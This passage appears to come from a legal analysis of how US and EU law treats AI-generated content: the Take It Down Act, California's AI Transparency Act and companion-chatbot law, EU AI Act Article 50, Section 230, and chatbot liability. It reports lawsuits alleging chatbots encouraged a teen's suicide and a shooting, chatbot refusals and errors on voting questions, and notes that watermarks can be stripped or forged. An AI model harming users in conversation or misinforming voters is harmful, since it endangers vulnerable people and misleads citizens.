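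This reasoning also helps justify covering forgeries, which are otherwise a harder case than real photographs. The state court decisions rested largely on privacy, and a forgery reveals no true private fact. It looks more like defamation if viewers believe it, or like harassment if they do not. The Act covers only forgeries that look real, which excludes crude cartoons but also some images that would be just as degrading.

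The Take It Down Act's criminal ban is easier to defend than its removal duty because the ban excludes images of public concern, whereas the removal duty covers any intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. In 2019 the *Daily Mail* published intimate photographs of Katie Hill, then a member of Congress. A California judge dismissed her lawsuit against the paper in 2021 because the pictures bore on her fitness for office. If a reader posted uncensored copies on X today, Hill could require X to remove them within 48 hours. She could not require the *Daily Mail* to remove them from its own site, because its editors choose what it publishes.

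### When the image spreads by another route

Suppose a student makes a realistic nude image of a classmate with an AI tool and posts it on Instagram. If the classmate asks Instagram to remove it, Instagram must do so within 48 hours. By then another student has emailed it to fifty people, a third has left printed copies in the cafeteria, and a fourth has posted it in a private group chat.

The student who sent the emails may have committed the federal crime, which covers publication through online services generally. The email company has no duty to delete the image from anyone's inbox. Congress had reason to exempt email, because the company would otherwise have to search through private mail. The state cannot fill the gap with its own removal duty, because Section 230 protects email providers too.

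Neither part of the federal Act covers the printed copies, because nobody used an online service to distribute them. Section 230 does not protect the student who printed them or a shop that made the copies, so state law can cover printed distribution. According to IAPP, almost every state has criminal laws on sexual deepfakes, though their definitions and penalties vary.

A television station is not a covered platform under the Take It Down Act, but this gap matters little in practice. Stations must obey the FCC's indecency rules and could be liable for choosing to air a nude picture of a schoolgirl, so they are unlikely to show one at any hour.

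Deepfakes shared in group chats are harder to remove. The FTC says the Take It Down Act covers messaging services, but the victim has to tell the company where the image is, and she may not belong to the group. If the service encrypts messages so that only participants can read them, the company cannot search for the image. Applying the same rules to every channel would not solve this problem, because either someone in the group would have to report the image or the company would have to weaken the privacy of all its users.

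She would also have to send a separate request to every site where the image appeared. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets an adult create a digital fingerprint of an image on her own device and share it with participating companies, which can then block matching copies. The service does not bind companies that have not joined, and a foreign site that ignores the FTC can keep the image up.

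Some legislators have therefore tried to regulate the tools that make such images. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which uses AI to undress people in photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, considers the ban far too broad and expects it to fail under the First Amendment, though he has no sympathy for these apps. A valid ban would stop some images before anyone could email, print or post them, but would do little about software people can already download and run on their own computers.

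## Disclosure duties for those who make, host or spread AI content: California and the European Union

A legislature can require AI tools to mark what they produce instead of banning them. Laws that do this took effect in California and the European Union on August 2, 2026. Companies that make image, video and audio generators must embed hidden information in each file showing that AI made it, although the EU gave older systems until December. Both laws assign duties by role, such as making a generator or running a social network, and the marking duty covers harmless content as well as deceptive content.

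### California's rules for companies that make generators

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, at first covered only companies that make AI generators. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for sites that host AI models, large online platforms, and makers of cameras and recorders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 942* (2024) describes a three-step plan behind these laws: mark artificial content as fake, mark genuine recordings as real, and make large platforms show the marks.

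SB 942 distinguished between a manifest disclosure, which people can see or hear, and a latent one, which is hidden in the file and read by software. A company whose generator had more than a million monthly visitors or users had to put a latent disclosure in the images, video and audio the generator created. The company also had to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure and give the public a free tool for checking whether its system had made or altered a file. The Act left out text because legislators thought marking text at scale was not yet feasible.

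These rules lasted eight weeks. On September 30, 2026, California enacted SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026), which took effect immediately. It removed the user threshold, so a start-up with fifty customers now has the same duties as Google. The hidden disclosure must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Minor changes such as cropping, sharpening or adjusting the brightness do not trigger the duty, though cropping a second person out of a photograph can greatly change its meaning.

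SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. Brendan Carr had made the same point against the FCC's labelling proposal in 2024. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a voting rights and technology group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for ordinary people to learn where a picture came from. The group is right about that, but users chose whether to add the label, and someone planning to deceive people would have left it off.

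The exemptions cover services that provide only video games their users did not make and, until 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had pointed out that people who cannot speak because of conditions such as ALS use AI voices in everyday conversation, and that a mark could label their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. A company that falsely claims the assistive technology exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 for each day of violation.

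The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A company that offered no checking tool from August 2 to the end of the month would owe $150,000, a trivial sum for the largest developers. The statute leaves unclear whether each unmarked image is a separate violation, which would make the penalties far larger. Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot, so a person shown in an unmarked fake would have to persuade one of these officials to take the case.

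### Hosting sites, large platforms and cameras

From January 1, 2027, sites that let people download a generator's source code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures. The rule is meant to address open-source software, which anyone may alter. A programmer can delete the few lines that add the mark, and in 2024 the committee's analysts accepted that a permanent mark was incompatible with freely alterable code. A site that follows the rule would not knowingly distribute the altered version, but people would keep the copies they already have. The clause that counts each day as a new violation lists generator makers, platforms and device makers, but not hosting sites.

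If a company that licenses its generator to another company learns that this customer has disabled the marks, the licensor has 72 hours to end the customer's access or send a notice. A customer that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If the customer does neither, the licensor must report it to the attorney general. The licensor has no duty to look for customers that have disabled the marks.

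Duties for large online platforms begin on the same day in January. The definition covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that can reach more than 100 people at once, if they had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous year. They must:

- detect provenance data, the information attached to or hidden in a file that records how it was made, if it follows a widely adopted standard;
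- tell users when that data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it;
- let users inspect the data;
- avoid knowingly removing it, as far as technically feasible.

Platforms do not have to determine whether an unmarked picture is artificial. Until SB 1000, they also had no duty to read marks in a generator company's proprietary format, though SB 942 arguably allowed such marks. SB 1000 closed this gap by requiring marks to comply or work with recognised industry standards.

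Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California after January 1, 2028 must by default record the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date. Their makers must also let users choose whether to include this information. Older phones will keep taking genuine photographs without it for years, so its absence will be little help in judging whether a picture is real.

### The first months

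Most of the evidence on compliance comes from a single test. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine thirteen companies whose products appeared to exceed California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. Of the tools the other companies offered, only one recognised every image made by its own company's generator. This is a poor result, because recognising a company's own output should be much easier than spotting AI content in general.

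SB 1000 may have legalised some of the failures. A company can now direct users to another firm's checking tool if that tool meets the Act's requirements and can read the company's marks. Officials could not continue a lawsuit they had filed before September 30 if the conduct was lawful under the new rules. Neither Indicator nor Gonzalez, a journalist at *Compliance Week* who reported on the test, mentions any action by California officials. Gonzalez expects Washington state to introduce similar requirements in January, followed by Oregon and New York.

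### One image from a generator to the evening news

Suppose that in February 2027 a man in Fresno asks a commercial image generator for a realistic photograph of a burning ballot drop box. The generator attaches a signed record to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. The signature lets software detect changes to the record. The generator may also add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. If the man had instead run a model on his own computer with the marking code removed, the picture would have had neither the record nor the watermark.

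If a user takes a screenshot of an AI-generated image, the new file lacks the original metadata, and the watermark may or may not survive. California's AI Transparency Act places no duties on users, so the user has not broken it, even if he took the screenshot to remove the record of the image's origin.

He then posts the screenshot on a large social network. The network must look for provenance data, but if none remains, it has nothing to show users. If he had posted the original file, the network would have had to tell users which generator made it. If he had used a forum with half a million users, or email, nobody would have had to check for provenance data, even if it was intact.

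A producer at a local television station sees the post and puts the picture on the evening news. The Act does not cover broadcasters. Any metadata that had survived would stay on the station's computer, because viewers receive a video signal, not the image file. A watermark might survive the conversion to video, but a suspicious viewer would have to photograph the screen and then guess which company's tool to try, since each tool only has to recognise its own company's output. The producer could have run the file through several of these tools before airing it, and giving journalists that chance is probably the most the Act can do for television audiences.

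SB 942 exempted services that provide only their own television, film or streaming content. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 cut that exemption back to video games, but stations still have no duty to label what they air, because the Act's listed roles never included merely showing AI content. Skall (2026), in *Special Report*, advises stations to adopt an AI policy and to obtain certifications from advertisers and programme suppliers about their use of AI. California also now requires ads shown in the state to disclose AI-generated performers, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*, but that rule does not cover pictures in news reports.

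Only the gap at the television station exists because the rule depends on the channel. California could try to close it by extending the platform rule to broadcasters, and viewers would then see a notice whenever the station received a marked file. They would still see no notice in this case, because the record was lost when the man took the screenshot.

### How well the marks survive

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) warns that common screenshot tools, file compression and programs such as Photoshop can strip watermarks fairly easily. It repeats this passage almost word for word from 2024, so the warning is not based on new measurements, but more recent tests support it. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that removes watermarks without access to the detector or knowledge of how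 the watermark works. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested was detectable in no more than 43% of images. Someone has to run this software deliberately, though, and a person who simply reposts a picture will often leave a good watermark intact.

Metadata fails more easily, and platforms have often ignored it. In October 2025, *Washington Post* journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with standard provenance data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial. The test used one video and took place more than a year before California's platform duties begin, but a published standard already existed and several of the companies had promised to use it.

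Marks can also be forged. The committee describes feeding a real photograph into a generator that returns it unchanged except for a new watermark. A politician could do this to make a damaging photograph look fake. SB 1000 now requires the mark to show whether the system created or altered the content, but this helps readers only a little, because "altered" does not indicate how much changed.

Another approach, suggested by the 2024 analysis, is for online generators to keep a record of everything they produce, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. The company could then compare the code of a suspicious picture with its list. No one can strip this record from the picture, because it is held on the company's own computers. But an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when someone alters a single pixel, so resaving the picture would prevent a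 match. Hashes designed to match similar images would cope better but would produce some false matches.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's marking rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that Article 50 divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. Deployers use AI systems for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity.

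A provider must put a machine-readable mark on its system's output so that it can be detected as artificial. The method must be effective, robust, reliable and able to work with other systems. Unlike California's law, this duty covers text. It does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

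The AI Act requires deployers to tell people clearly that a deepfake is artificial, no later than when they first see or hear it. The small-print notice at the end of Ken Paxton's ad with a dancing John Cornyn would probably have failed this test. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one because it includes realistic fakes of objects, places and events, so the burning drop box would count even though nobody appears in it.

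Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still be disclosed, but the deployer may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, which discusses a draft of the guidelines, warns that any doubt about whether a work qualifies will take it out of this lighter regime. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label after an editor has checked it, but it must disclose a deepfake printed beside it.

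The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated July 8, changed only part of the timetable. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to mark their output, while newer ones had to comply immediately. That extension has now expired. Deployers got no extra time, and according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody has to mark content that was already circulating on August 2. The regulation also bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

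Fines in the EU can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports, so a large company risks a heavier penalty there than in California. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to use several layers of marking, which makes sense because a single layer fails easily. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the code that commits them to building a detector. The chairs of the working group that negotiated that part credit California's Act with helping them define the part's rules, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026).

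The table compares the duties under California's Transparency Act and under Article 50.

| Role | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of an image generator | Hidden disclosure and free checking tool | Machine-readable mark |
| Company or campaign that uses AI to make a deepfake | None | Tell the audience |
| Private person who makes a deepfake for fun | None | None |
| Site that offers generators for download | From 2027, may not knowingly offer ones without disclosures | None for hosting alone |
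| Large social network | From 2027, read and show standard provenance data | None for other people's posts |
| Television station airing someone else's picture | None | None |
| Television station airing a deepfake it made | None | Tell the audience |
| Camera maker | From 2028, mark recordings by default | None |

The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content to keep the marks on it. It also expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as a contract with a distributor, so that the label reaches the audience. If an advertising agency in Lyon makes a deepfake for television, the agency has the legal duty to disclose it and must get the station to cooperate. If a teenager makes the deepfake and a station airs it as news, neither has a duty under Article 50.

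The distribution channel can also determine whether EU rules cover someone abroad. The guidelines apply the deployer's duty to people outside the EU who foresee that their output will be used there, and give posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as an example. Taken literally, this means a campaign committee in a Texas Senate race would owe Europeans a disclosure if it put a deepfake on YouTube, but not if it aired the deepfake only on a Dallas station. European regulators seem unlikely to pursue such a case.

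### The compelled speech objection

The First Amendment protects people against compelled speech as well as censorship, even when the required words are true. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity. A company that offers an AI generator could argue that California likewise forces it to attach a message to every picture and forces its customers to carry that message.

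California's best reply comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about what it sells. Such a rule need only be reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. In 2014, a federal appeals court used this reasoning to uphold a requirement that meat labels name the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A label naming the AI system that made a piece of content and the date it was made looks like the same sort of statement about a product.

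The Supreme Court narrowed that reply in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required pregnancy centres to display. It said the lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial information about a business's own services, and it rejected one of the notices because the state could point only to a hypothetical harm. A generator's customers may not be selling anything. When Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839, he held that a law forcing people to label noncommercial speech is subject to strict scrutiny, and the Babylon Bee's jokes are still noncommercial speech when they are made with a commercial tool.

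A hidden mark is still easier to defend than the disclaimers in state election laws. It does not change how a joke looks, it applies whatever the picture shows, and nobody has to judge whether the picture is misleading. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of another state law because it made social networks report their policies on contested categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Recording the software and the date requires no opinion on such categories. The defence weakens in 2027, when large platforms must tell users about the hidden information, so a satirist's joke may then appear with an AI notice.

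The unique identifier could also weaken anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. SB 1000 generally bars the checking tool from revealing personal information without consent, but it does not stop a generator company from keeping its own record of which account made which picture. With a court order, an official might be able to use that record to trace an anonymous cartoon to the person who made it. Forbidding companies to link identifiers to accounts would address this problem, but it would also protect the man who faked the burning drop box.

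No court appears to have decided whether the Transparency Act satisfies the First Amendment. Technology trade groups, including NetChoice, opposed SB 942 in 2024, but by June 2026 no organisation had registered opposition to SB 1000. That makes an early lawsuit from the largest companies less likely. Small developers, whom the Act did not cover until September, may still object.

The platform duties may be more vulnerable under Section 230 than under the First Amendment. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* and told lower courts to ask whether required explanations from platforms would unduly burden their expression. But Judge Mendez held that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers under Section 230, partly because it made them add labels to users' posts. A platform could make the same argument against a required provenance notice. California could answer that the platform only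 passes on information already in the file and makes no decision about the post. It could also argue that the ban on removing data concerns how the platform processes files.

For hosting sites, the free speech problem is that the Act restricts publishing by forbidding them to distribute certain software. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court in New York applied only intermediate scrutiny to a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. California could defend the hosting rule on the same ground, but it would have to explain how much the rule achieves when Californians can download the same model from a server abroad.

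## Chatbot answers, which have no distribution channel

California's marking rules leave out text, which makes up most of what people get from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Suppose a voter in Phoenix asks one of them for the last day of early voting and gets the wrong date. The chatbot generated the answer when she asked, and perhaps nobody else will read it. It reached her over the internet, but it would have the same content and maker if it had come through a telephone or her car's speakers.

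None of the roles in existing law fits a chatbot's exchange with a user. No broadcaster decided to air the answer, no campaign paid for it, and no other user posted it. Even the state laws that forbid deepfakes in any medium are written for a picture or recording that somebody makes and then spreads. The rules that apply to a chatbot therefore depend on how courts classify its answers, which they have only begun to do.

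### Whether chatbot output is speech, and whose

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or teachers. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, downloaded it in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, some of the conversations were sexual, he grew withdrawn, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed Character Technologies' technology.

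The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the characters say. She agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying its beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared conversations with its characters to those with video game characters and with people on social networks, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway wanted to know how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, and the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) do the same.

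In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway relied on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand a decision to an AI tool. On May 21, 2025, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, and she let most of the case continue. She left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Her order does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

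Free speech advocates criticised it anyway. FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new means of communication. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative research group AEI, called it "unfortunate" that chatbot output might not be speech. Their objection has some force because courts do not normally ask a publisher to prove that a page of English prose is expressive. Conway would reply that a person chose the words on that page.

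Garcia's lawyers made the same point by citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which a couple who charged people to hear their talking cat, Blackie, objected to paying for a business licence. The court joked that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself" and did not need his owners to assert his rights. National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that Garcia read the case as a serious obstacle to a claim of speech without a human speaker, while the company called it misplaced. Conway cited it in a footnote for the narrower point that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, which leaves the question of its listeners' rights.

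*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content. Posts, images and reviews made with AI convey ideas that people use in governing themselves, unlike car alarms or satellite navigation directions. Listeners also have their own interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it, and the Supreme Court protected corporate speech partly for that reason. Finally, people write the prompts, design the systems and read the results, so denying protection would ignore the human part of the exchange. Mei nevertheless wants courts to rebuild the doctrine, because it now defeats laws meant to protect children and elections.

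The listener argument is the most persuasive of these for a chatbot, since a reader can learn from an answer that nobody intended. The argument about human involvement is weaker, because the engineers who trained the model did not choose the sentence it produced for the voter in Phoenix, and she supplied only the question. Mei's own contrast with navigation systems also creates a difficulty, because an essay on a candidate's record conveys ideas, but the address of a polling place looks much like driving directions. Courts might protect some of a chatbot's answers and not others, which would be awkward when one reply contains both kinds.

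If a company calls a chatbot's answer its own speech to claim First Amendment protection, it weakens any argument that Section 230 applies, because that statute covers only information from somebody else. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to listen.

### Section 230 and text that a company generates

Section 230 does not cover a service's own content. One could argue that it still protects chatbots because a language model learns from text that other people wrote and answers prompts that other people type, so the company only processes their information. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend the statute "as far as possible", noting that some had excused companies whose algorithms treated all content alike.

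Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a Section 230 defense should fail when the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It uses law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. The part of Section 230 that protects content moderation does not help either, because it concerns removing other people's material. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not cover chatbots. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 argument, saying that AI can produce content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

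A 2026 ruling on advertising supports that side. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money in a Chinese penny-stock scheme sued over fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the investors alleged the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which takes an advertiser's message and generates new text and images around it. Judge Richard Seeborg held in March that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation by Meta. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, but it "is still the creation of Meta".

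On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers wrote. Both groups of plaintiffs saw fraudulent ads on the same social networks, so the different results cannot be due to the channel.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June for another reason. Federal law bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the bar. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. The bar would not block a suit by a voter given a wrong date or by the parent of a child harmed by a companion chatbot.

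The reasoning in *Bouck* fits chatbots more easily than ads, because a scammer wrote the first version of the ad, whereas the voter in Phoenix asked a question and made no claim. But the ruling came from a trial judge who had to accept the investors' account of how the tool worked. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey published in August, reported that courts had yet to settle how Section 230 applies to features that transform or summarise content. It also cited a 2024 decision, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the same California court let a platform keep its protection after using AI to moderate posts. The two rulings are compatible because removing a user's post is a decision about somebody else's words.

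Many answers mix text copied from sources with text the model generates. Goldman's blog suggests that Section 230 might still cover words a model copies exactly from a source. If a chatbot quotes an out-of-date page from a county website, with a link, the county wrote the false date, and the company has a fair argument that it only passed the date on. If the chatbot instead combines that page with a news report and produces a date that appears in neither, the company can't attribute the date to another author. Search engines now show both kinds of text on one screen, with a generated summary above a list of links, and different rules may apply to each.

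Congress has not settled whether AI companies are immune under Section 230 for content their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that they are not, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Section 230 may also be less useful to companies even where it applies. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal, treating the statute as a defence to liability and not as a right to avoid being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, object that the law's main benefit was the quick dismissal of bad cases. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are growing more reluctant to apply the law to generative AI at the start of a case.

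### Whether a chatbot is a product

If neither defence works, an injured person still needs a legal claim. Product liability is attractive because Florida, like most states, holds the maker of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. But courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court held that its publisher was not liable for the book's contents.

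In *Garcia*, Conway separated the app's design from its contents. She drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The app was a product for that claim because the harm did not come from any idea in it. Some of Garcia's complaints were about what the characters wrote, including remarks about suicide, and these complaints would not support a product claim. She also complained that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway allowed the product claims insofar as they arose from design defects of this kind.

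The distinction between design and content is hard to apply to chatbots. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. A character that claims to be a real person is harder to classify, because the company may have built in that behaviour, but the user sees it only as words. The designer of a conventional app writes the code while somebody else writes the content, but training shapes both a chatbot's design and what it says, so a plaintiff can often describe a harmful sentence as the result of a defective design.

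The *Winter* court's distinction between aeronautical charts and a mushroom book may help. The court accepted that other courts had treated the charts as products, because pilots use them like a compass, but it did not treat the book as one. A chatbot that gives step-by-step directions to a polling place resembles the chart, and one that discusses a candidate's record resembles the book.

Ordinary negligence and defamation claims do not require a product, but they can also fail. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the statement. Such cases become harder to win as companies warn more prominently that their chatbots make mistakes.

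Claims over violence raise the question of what the company could foresee. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack also had to answer a First Amendment defence, so the question that the *Garcia* settlement left open is now before another federal court.

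### California's law on companion chatbots

California avoided some of these questions by imposing duties on a type of service, the companion chatbot. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition does not depend on whether the user reaches the chatbot through an app, a website or text messages.

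All operators must keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, such as by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must:

- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
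- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual material or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts. People can sue under SB 243 for $1,000 per violation, whereas only public officials can enforce the Transparency Act. A parent who sues under SB 243 does not have to persuade a judge that an app is a product.

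The law closely follows the allegations in *Garcia*, but its protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor. The complaint alleged that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages. A company that never asks for users' ages will know of fewer minors, so it will have to give fewer reminders.

The law also has boundary problems, but they concern types of service rather than channels. It generally excludes customer service bots, business tools, video games and voice assistants. A teenager could have much the same conversation with a fantasy queen in a companion app and in a game, but only the app would clearly be covered. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an all-purpose assistant, but many people use it for company as well as homework, so the words "capable of meeting a user's social needs" could cover it.

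If courts decide that chatbot output is speech, states will have to defend some of these duties. *Zauderer* lets a state require a business to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human. A company could object to having to advise users to take a break, because that advice is not a fact about the service. *Paxton*, the Texas age-check case, supports the limit on sexual material for minors.

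### Wrong answers about voting

SB 243 does not require a chatbot's answers to be accurate, and voters asked chatbots many questions before the 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Its contractor, Dewey Digital, questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, word for word, about voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races for Congress and governor. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers.

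In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained outdated or false information, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the voting answers to some questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

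Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question, since Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner wants AI companies to add quality controls, and said that systems that cannot get simple facts right should not be supplying them. But a chatbot that refused every question about voting would also withhold its accurate answers, and most answers in the sample contained no clear error.

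Other tests found problems, although their numbers are not comparable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that the research firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The States United Democracy Center, which works on election administration, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

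The table applies the rules from earlier sections to the voter in Phoenix who got the wrong date.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rules for stations and cable systems | No | They do not cover chatbots |
| 1991 law on automated calls | Only if the chatbot phones her with an AI voice | It regulates callers, and she started the exchange |
| FEC notices about who paid | No | Nobody bought an ad |
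| State laws on political deepfakes | No | The answer does not imitate a real person |
| State bans on lies about how to vote | Almost never | They usually require a knowing falsehood |
| California's Transparency Act | No | It leaves out text |
| EU marking rules | Only for systems or answers used in the EU | The mark shows that AI wrote the text, not whether it is right |
| SB 243 | Perhaps to the service, but not to this error | It has no rule on accuracy |
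| FTC's ban on deceptive practices | Possibly | The company may have misled customers about how reliable the chatbot is |

The bans on lies about voting come closest to covering the harm, but they fail because they depend on what the company knows or intends. OpenAI does not know that a particular answer out of millions is false, and it does not want anyone to miss an election. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg refused to let Meta plead ignorance of scam ads merely because software had reviewed them. Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over when a machine can be said to know something. Even under Seeborg's approach, a voter would need evidence that the company ignored obvious signs of error, such as repeated complaints from election officials about the same date.

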